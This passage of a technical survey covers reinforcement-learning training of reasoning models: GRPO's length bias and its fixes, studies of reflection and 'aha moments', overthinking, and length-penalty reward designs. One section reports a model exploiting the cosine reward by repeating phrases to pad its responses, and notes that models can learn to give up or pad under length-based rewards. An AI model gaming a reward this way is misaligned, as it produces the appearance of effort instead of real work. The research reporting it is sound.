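where $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by the old one. The trouble comes from dividing by $L_i$. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets a weight of −0.01. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets only −0.001.

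A model that has just reached a wrong answer might stop, or it might write "Wait" and continue for another 900 tokens without fixing the answer. In the short rollout, the update lowers the probability of stopping with a weight of −0.01. In the long one, it lowers the probability of "Wait" with a weight of −0.001. Because stopping is penalized more, "Wait" becomes more likely relative to stopping even though it didn't help, and the model learns to write longer responses when it is wrong. The effect is reversed for correct responses, which get shorter because tokens in a short correct rollout receive a larger reward than those in a long one.

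It is less clear whether this happened to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's 2024 paper introducing GRPO includes the division by length, but the formula in the R1 paper uses the probability of each whole response and doesn't show the division. The measured lengths don't suggest a strong effect. Before training, V3-Base's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. After training, R1-Zero's averaged 8,206 and 4,965. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones in both cases, whereas the bias should have raised this ratio. However, these averages exclude responses that reached the length limit, which may include the longest wrong answers.

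The researchers found the same division by length in GRPO and in five widely used implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same fixed length, so dividing by length affects them all equally.

### Removing the bias

The corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each rollout's length. Each token in a wrong answer then gets the same weight however long the answer is.

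Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage is just the reward minus the group's average. If eight of 16 rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it roughly quadruples them. The original GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

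The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer at first under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing once the reward began to level off. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Some of the growth in this experiment was therefore an artifact of GRPO's objective, but the early growth remained after the correction.

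Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs raised its average on the same five benchmarks to 51.4%. The size of the gain depends on how the base model was prompted. It averaged 26.5% with the standard Qwen prompt format, 38.2% with only the question, and 0% with R1-Zero's format. Some of the apparent learning in such experiments is therefore recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

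*PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning libraries now weight all tokens in a group equally. They divide by the total number of tokens instead of by each rollout's own length, as the original form did. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the original form and again found that wrong answers tended to be much longer than correct ones.

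### From rare to common

Reinforcement learning can still matter even if base models already reflect. Reflection that appears in only a few responses, often at useless moments, helps a model little, and training that makes it frequent and well timed would be an improvement. Liu and colleagues similarly suggested in their pilot study that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, since only reflection that leads to correct answers earns the full reward.

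Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models on about 8,000 math problems each, rewarding only correct answers and using a version of GRPO without the division by length. They used GPT-4o to label responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and tracked the share that contained each of four behaviors: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through all the cases). The table shows seven of the models, with accuracy averaged over six math benchmarks.

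| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in labeled behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold |
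| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Little change from a high level |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Little change from a high level |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | Low throughout |

The results for Mistral-Small-24B fit the reply well. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, sees that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility", and finds the correct answer. The base model doesn't check its answer. On two contest benchmarks, the trained model was at least 13 percentage points more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once, even with up to 128 attempts, so training did more than help the model choose among answers it could already produce.

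The gains are hard to attribute to more reflection, because the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models improved by 15 and 16 points while reflecting about as often as before. Their checks may have become better timed or more accurate, but the share of responses containing reflection doesn't measure that. Mistral-7B improved with little reflection, mostly on grade-school word problems, although many of its responses degenerated into gibberish in mixed languages.

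The labels need some caution. GPT-4o was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which encourages generous labeling. Longer responses also have more room for at least one check, and DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. But keywords were a less reliable measure. In that model, words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare throughout training while the labeled behaviors rose. When Zeng and colleagues read the responses, they found real checks that used none of the listed words, including one in which the model recalculated a dot product before using it.

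They also found that fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning, the usual practice before R1, could suppress the behaviors. When they first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality math solutions, its accuracy started higher but peaked lower than that of the model trained directly from the base, and it verified and backtracked less often. The effect grew with more fine-tuning. This agrees with the priming experiments, since short solutions teach a model to do without the behaviors that reinforcement learning could otherwise have strengthened.

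In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on questions about where objects are in a picture. The model began to write phrases like "But wait! I can think of something else", and its accuracy on a visual benchmark rose from 31.4% to 59.5%. When they gave the instruction-tuned version the same kind of training, its reasoning shrank to a generic sentence or two, but its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, so the version without an aha moment scored higher. Rewarding that version for longer responses made them longer but not more accurate.

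### Training only where the reasoning branches

Alibaba's Qwen team looked at traces one token at a time. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how uncertain a model is at each position using entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $t$. If one token has a probability close to 1, the entropy is close to 0. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is about 0.69.

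The researchers collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. At about half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. The most predictable tokens were mainly the ends of words and pieces of code or mathematical expressions. The least predictable included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". They call these forking tokens because the choice made there determines which direction the reasoning takes.

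This observation led the researchers to train on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch, whereas GRPO normally uses every token in a rollout. They compared this with training on all tokens using DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
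| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only 20% of the tokens did not hurt the smallest model and improved the two larger ones, while training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. The scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on a programming benchmark, although the training data was mostly mathematical. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B first needed fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses, and its AIME scores stayed low with either method, so the researchers found that comparison less convincing.

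The method selects tokens by uncertainty, regardless of meaning. It trains on "suppose" and "thus" as well as "wait", so its success doesn't show that reflection in particular matters. It also lengthened responses by about 1,400 to 2,900 tokens on average, and some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

One of the paper's measurements bears on whether reinforcement learning creates something new. After 1,360 steps of training, Qwen3-14B still shared about 87% of its highest-entropy positions with its base version. Training mostly kept the original branching points, and it changed the model's uncertainty most at those points.

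### How often reflection changes an answer

Until late 2025, most of the evidence concerned how often models reflect. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how reflection affects the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used another language model to mark every line where a trace reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. People who checked 426 of these marks judged 94% of them correct.

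More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text written after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because many reflections follow a correct answer and have nothing to fix. A better comparison comes from an experiment in which software ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first answer it detected. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, where the model is nearly perfect, it had removed more than half. Some of these gains may be overstated because the detector stopped the reasoning too early, but preventing a fifth of a model's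 errors is worthwhile if the extra tokens are cheap enough.

The definition also leaves out checking before the first answer. By this measure, a model that notices a bad substitution halfway through a proof and starts again hasn't reflected. On harder problems, the first answer came later and the models reflected less afterward, so more of their useful checking may have happened before the first answer, where the study didn't count it.

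Kang and colleagues then asked what reflection contributes as training data. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the correct answer more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

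With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on six answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers (3.75 points), and only 0.3 points from later corrections. The researchers suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, though they didn't test this directly. Training on reflections that fix mistakes didn't teach the models to fix mistakes either. As the share of problems with such traces rose from 0% to 100%, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at about 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen.

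Reinforcement learning also improved first answers much more than it increased the benefit of later reflection. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This is the best evidence against the idea that these models improve by learning to correct their finished answers, though they may still learn to catch mistakes before they finish an answer.

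d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at those earlier changes of course. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on math, and the smallest Qwen model on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles as well. They saved a copy of each model every 50 steps and collected more than a million traces. GPT-4o judged whether each trace abandoned one strategy for another. Such shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces, didn't become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy.

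They also set a strict standard for an aha moment, and almost nothing met it. Earlier versions of the model must have consistently failed the problem and rarely shifted strategy on it, and the current model's traces with a shift must succeed more often than its traces overall.

This is a weaker test of R1-Zero than the study's scale suggests. The models trained for at most 1,000 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and learned little. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 and still solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors that lead to success, so a useful behavior has little chance to spread in a model that rarely succeeds. Traces with shifts may also be less accurate only because models change strategy when an approach is failing.

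Reflection can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO and described "Oops Moments", in which the model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. In one example, it writes "Wait, let me double check", raises a complication about different kinds of graph, and gives the wrong answer, 15. Liu and colleagues had seen the same behavior a year earlier in a model without reinforcement learning, so the training hadn't removed it.

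d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had more success when they decided for themselves when a model should reconsider. They let it finish an answer, then asked again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and compared the answers it had been least certain about with the rest. Reconsidering under high uncertainty improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 8.4 points on MATH-500. The models' own shifts in strategy were not reliably helpful even when uncertainty was high.

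## December 2024 to 2026: overthinking and penalties on length

Reconsidering a finished answer rarely changes it, but every extra token adds delay and expense. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, were among the first to study this waste. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, they asked QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. The model wrote 901 tokens and reached the answer 13 times. After stating that the sum is 5, it counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. The researchers called this "overthinking," meaning that a model generates many tokens after the answer is settled or on problems that don't need them. To reduce it, they trained the model on shortened traces. Most later researchers instead changed the reward so that longer responses scored lower.

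### Counting the solutions in a trace

Chen and colleagues measured how common the pattern was by using a language model to divide traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into successive solutions, each of which states an answer. The three sets of math problems ranged from elementary-school exercises (ASDIV) to MATH-500. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer at all, the first solution was already correct. Easier problems got more solutions; R1 averaged 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest.

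The researchers measured the waste with a score called outcome efficiency:

$$e = \begin{cases} F/T & \text{if the response contains a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $F$ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer. A model's score on a test is the average of $e$ over its problems. The 901-token response to 2 + 3 reached its first solution in 39 tokens, so it scores 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 41.9% on ASDIV and 52.3% on MATH-500.

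This efficiency score depends on the answer key, which the model doesn't have. A check that confirms a correct answer counts as waste, although the same habit might catch a mistake on the next problem. A low score therefore means that the trace could have been shorter, but we can't tell from it how much checking a model can safely skip.

The training experiment tests that more directly. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ-32B-Preview for each training problem and discarded the wrong ones. They then used preference optimization, which trains a model to make one response in a pair more likely relative to the other. The longest correct response was always the rejected one. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for different choices of the preferred response.

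| Preferred response | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest correct response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| First correct solution only | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| First correct solution plus one check | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Only solutions that add a new strategy | 91.8% | 1,286 |

On MATH-500, the version that kept one check gave responses about 45% shorter than the original's and solved one fewer problem out of 500. The version without the check solved ten fewer than the original. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction on MATH-500 as 48.6%, but that figure matches the results for ASDIV.) The nine-problem difference between the two versions is modest evidence that checking the answer once helps, and the other solutions seem to have added very little. On AIME 2024, the version with one check solved 13 problems using 5,155 tokens, while the original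 solved 14 using 9,481.

### What an outcome reward leaves unpenalized

An outcome reward does not encourage brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to formalize this observation as a theorem in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*.

In their model, solving a problem takes $K$ successful steps. At each turn, the reasoner can try to advance, idle or stop. An attempt to advance succeeds with probability $p$. Idling stands for rephrasing and rechecking, and achieves nothing. The reasoner earns 1 if it has at least $K$ successes when it stops, and training maximizes

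$$J = P(\text{at least } K \text{ successes}) - \lambda\, E[T]$$

where $E[T]$ is the expected number of turns and $\lambda$ is the price of a turn. An outcome reward sets $\lambda$ to zero.

The theorem's claim that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal when $\lambda = 0$ is too strong. A counterexample within the model is a reasoner that keeps trying to advance until it has $K$ successes and then stops. This strategy always succeeds eventually, so no other strategy can beat it. It takes an average of $K/p + 1$ turns, including the one used to stop, which is seven turns when $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$.

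A weaker conclusion does hold. Without a penalty on length, a reasoner that idles for 1,000 turns before stopping also earns the full reward, so training does not favor the shorter strategy. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ per turn is enough to separate them: the shorter strategy scores 0.9993 and the longer one about 0.90.

The model also assumes that attempts succeed independently, that the reasoner always knows how much progress it has made and never loses any, and that there is no limit on length. Real models sometimes abandon a correct answer as they keep reasoning, and training runs cap the length of a rollout. The result explains why an outcome reward doesn't remove overthinking once it appears, but not where the habit comes from. It may come from the traces a model learned from or, in some training runs, from GRPO's length bias.

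Zhai and colleagues also measured how much of a trace a model could do without. They took 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models, truncated each one after every step in turn, and made the model answer from each partial trace. The redundancy of a trace is the share of its steps that come after the earliest cut with a correct answer. It averaged between 61% and 93%, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures probably overstate the waste, since every cut gives the model another chance to guess correctly and some problems need hardly any reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial traces, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

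### Kimi k1.5's length penalty

Moonshot AI put a price on length in January 2025. Accuracy had improved as Kimi k1.5's responses grew during reinforcement learning, but long traces made the model expensive to train and run, and the researchers noted that people often dislike overthinking. The penalty in *Kimi k1.5* compares each response with the others for the same problem:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

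$L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The length reward is $\lambda_i$ for a correct response and the lower of $\lambda_i$ and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong response is never rewarded for being short. If a model gives correct responses of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and a wrong response of 3,000, the length rewards are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Moonshot multiplied these rewards by a weight and added them to the outcome reward.

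In early experiments, the penalty slowed down the first part of training. Moonshot therefore trained without it at first, then applied it at constant strength for the rest of the run. The formula suggests one reason for the slowdown. Early in training, a model often gets every attempt at a problem wrong, so the outcome reward alone provides no training signal. With the penalty, wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, so the problem only trains the model to give shorter answers.

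*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a more general argument. Suppose accuracy rises with length and eventually levels off. With a fixed price $\lambda$ per token, training maximizes

$$J(L) = \text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$$

With a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the best length is the point where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to accuracy. Accuracy is always still rising at that point, so any fixed penalty lowers accuracy somewhat. The same is true of a penalty that starts late, but a late start gives the model time to learn to solve the problems first. The paper goes further and proposes a length bonus early in training that gradually turns into a penalty.

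### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, also saw response lengths grow uncontrollably, but they treated wrong answers in nearly the opposite way. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until many reached the 16,000-token context limit before finishing. Training accuracy fell, at times to almost zero.

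Their replacement, the cosine reward, depends on both correctness and length:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{CosFn}(L, L_{\max}, r_0^c, r_L^c) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \text{CosFn}(L, L_{\max}, r_0^w, r_L^w) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ r_e & \text{if } L = L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

CosFn follows a cosine curve from $r_0$, the reward for a response of length zero, to $r_L$, the reward at the length limit $L_{\max}$. The superscripts stand for correct and wrong, and $r_e$ is a separate penalty for reaching the limit. The researchers chose values that gave every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one. The reward falls with length for correct answers but rises for wrong ones, so a model that hasn't found the answer does better to keep trying. For example, if the reward goes from 2 down to 1 for correct answers and from −1 up to 0 for wrong ones, a response half the maximum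 length earns 1.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong.

The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable and improved benchmark scores. It was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers let the reward for correct answers rise with length, responses became far longer.

With enough training, the model learned to exploit the reward on hard questions by repeating itself to make its responses longer. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer new approaches. The researchers added a penalty on repeated phrases to counter this. Their experience and Moonshot's show that rewarding or penalizing wrong answers for their length is risky, because a model can learn to give up if long ones are penalized or to pad its responses if short ones are.

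### Comparing correct answers with each other

Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette proposed a method in February 2025 that avoids both problems by leaving wrong answers at zero. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes it, the method compares the length of each correct response with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the correct responses to the same problem:

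$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\dfrac{L_i - \mu}{s}\right) & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For two correct answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the mean length is 1,500 and the standard deviation is 500, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the rewards are about 0.95 and 0.85. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

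Under GRPO, lowering $\alpha$ doesn't make the penalty gentler when every response in a group is correct, as often happens on easy problems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences, as it did with DeepSeek's language reward. Of the two answers above, the longer gets an advantage of −1 and the shorter gets +1, whether $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.01. The original method used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

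### Training a model to hit a length

These penalties all produce one typical length for each kind of problem. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a target drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

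where $n$ is the actual length and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. The penalty works in both directions. If the target is 3,000 tokens and the model has the answer after 500, stopping there reduces its reward by 0.75, so it learns to use up the remaining tokens.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

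The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. With the same $\alpha$, the reward for a correct answer is 0.5 if its length matches the target, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. The reward for a wrong answer is 0 at any length. Because the reward declines gradually, the model can still learn from answers that slightly overshoot the target, which it couldn't with a hard cutoff.

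The researchers made L1 by further training DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that others had made by applying reinforcement learning to one of DeepSeek's distilled models. On math benchmarks, L1's average response length was within about 3% of the target, though the typical error for an individual response was about 18%. On general-knowledge questions, the average was off by about 40%. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing. The comparison fairly shows the value of training, because budget forcing interrupts a model that had not been trained to work within a limit.

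Aggarwal and Welleck also found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in the model's 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. Most words associated with exploring alternatives were relatively less frequent in the longer responses, although "alternatively" was not. Short responses without much checking could still score well. At around 800 tokens per response, L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four math benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o.

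### Matching the penalty to the difficulty

Users often don't know how hard a problem is, and a single length limit for all problems tends to hurt performance on hard ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the simplest length control, a low cap on rollouts during training, where any response that reaches the cap counts as wrong. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model used 71% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by only 1.6 points. On AIME 2024, however, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 24.8%, and with a cap of 4,096 tokens it fell to 19.2%. Before training, more than 75% of the model's AIME responses had exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500.

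The researchers' own method, Laser, replaces the cap with a bonus:

$$R = C + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct and } L \leq L_T]$$

$C$ is +1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and $L_T$ is a target length. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,900 tokens receives a reward of 1.5, and one of 4,100 receives 1. Truncation would have treated the second as a failure. The bonus is the same for every correct answer within the target, so making such an answer even shorter doesn't increase its reward.

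Another version, Laser-D, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of the model's own attempts succeed, and gives each group its own target length. It regularly recalculates the targets from a small sample of problems as the model changes. Laser-D and a close variant raised the distilled model's AIME 2024 score by 6.1 points while cutting its token use by 63%. Liu and colleagues found fewer redundant self-reflections in the traces afterward, although the reward counted only tokens.

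Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, made the adjustment continuous. Their adaptive length penalty, ALP, is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, L \max\!\left(p, \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the $K$ attempts at a problem that succeeded. A token costs more on a problem the model always solves than on one it rarely solves. ALP halved the token use of DeepScaleR-1.5B with little loss of accuracy. The trained model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original.

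It is less clear that the formula's adjustment for difficulty caused this result. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.0000001, so even a 10,000-token response to a problem the model always solves is penalized by only 0.001. In a group with both right and wrong answers, that is negligible next to the difference of 1 for correctness. The penalty matters mainly when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because GRPO then magnifies it. Easy problems produce all-correct groups more often, so GRPO by itself would put most of the pressure to shorten responses on easy problems. A model that other researchers had trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which makes no explicit adjustment for difficulty, also reached a ratio of 4.57.

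### How length penalties go wrong

A length penalty can lead training to discourage a correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, point out that subtracting a length term changes how all the answers in a group compare. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. Correct answers of 1,000, 1,000 and 7,000 tokens then earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. With one wrong answer in the group, the average is 0.525, so the longest correct answer is below average and gets an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes that solution less likely, although it may contain the only approach that works on harder problems of the same kind.

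Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe a related problem, which they call dilution of the length baseline. Let $\rho$ be the share of correct answers in a group, $\bar{L}$ their average length and $\gamma$ the price of a token. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

$$A_i = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\,(L_i - \rho \bar{L})$$

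A fair formula would compare $L_i$ with $\bar{L}$, but wrong answers earn zero at any length, which lowers the baseline to $\rho\bar{L}$. If half the answers are correct and each correct answer has 4,000 tokens, the formula treats each one as 2,000 tokens too long. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo much of this. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the correct answers in this example earn 0.6 and the wrong ones 0, so their advantages after the division are +1 and −1, the same as without a penalty. The lower baseline therefore matters most for algorithms that skip the division.

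Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems, which need long traces, and too lenient on easy ones, but in their own results accuracy fell most on the easiest problems. When they trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with GRPO and a fixed penalty, its average response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. The training set contained only contest problems, so the model may have learned from them to keep all its responses short, and then skipped steps it needed on the word problems.

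Other researchers have seen the same collapse into very short answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that training collapsed when they used Kimi k1.5's length reward. They blame its length term, which applies even to wrong answers and so lets a model raise its reward without solving anything. They also tested Arora and Zanette's penalty. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 87.2% on MATH-500, while models trained with the penalty scored 60.5% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and only 76.0% at $\alpha = 0.01$. Scores on AIME 2024 barely changed.

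That result probably isn't typical. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, tested the same method on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and found a much smaller loss on MATH problems, where it scored 82.0% compared with 85.3% for ordinary GRPO. The penalty's effect seems to depend heavily on the base model and the training settings. Developers have taken precautions anyway. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the Light-R1 project limited the reward for short correct answers to prevent length from collapsing early in training. Su and Cardie's method adjusts the size of the penalty according to the model's current accuracy.

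### Corrections from late 2025 and 2026

The simplest correction is to leave the penalty unchanged and improve the rest of the training. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that truncation lowers accuracy mainly because researchers combine it with poorly tuned reinforcement learning. They kept truncation as the only length penalty, but scaled rewards over a whole batch of problems instead of one group, allowed larger updates, and filtered the problems during training. They report responses more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods. Scaling over the whole batch should also prevent GRPO from magnifying trivial differences within a group.

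Peng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for correctness, using all the responses, and for length, using only the correct ones. They multiply the length advantage by the share of correct responses and subtract the result from the correctness advantage. The length penalty is therefore weak when only one response in eight is correct and reaches full strength when all eight are. With this method, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview kept its original 86.9% on GSM8K with 672 tokens per response. On AIME 2025 it scored 29.8%, higher than with the fixed penalty, and used slightly fewer tokens.

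Li and colleagues multiply instead of adding:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L_i/\bar{L}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average length of all the responses in the group. With $\alpha = 1$, a correct answer earns 0.5 if its length is average, 0.67 if it is half the average, and 0.33 if it is twice the average. A wrong answer earns zero at any length. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 44.0% and shortened responses from about 12,900 tokens to 8,800. When the original reward is 0 or 1, though, multiplying it by a length factor penalizes length only in correct answers. Arora and Zanette's reward does that too, so multiplication alone can't explain why the new reward did better. Multiplication matters more for graded rewards, such as scores for the quality of a chat response.

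LACONIC sets an average budget of $B$ tokens and lets the price of exceeding it vary during training:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda \max\!\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

After each batch, the software raises $\lambda$ if the average response was over the budget and lowers it otherwise. Liu and colleagues had first tried the same penalty without the minimum of zero. That version kept rewarding shorter responses even within the budget, and responses became extremely short. They also cap $\lambda$ so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a hard limit of 4,000, the cap is 1, and a correct answer at the limit earns 0 at worst.

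With this method, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview used 52% fewer tokens, and its average score on four math benchmarks fell by only 0.78 points. On one of the four, AIME 2024, its score fell more, from 38.8% to 34.8%. Even a budget that applies only on average seems to lower accuracy on the problems that need the most reasoning.

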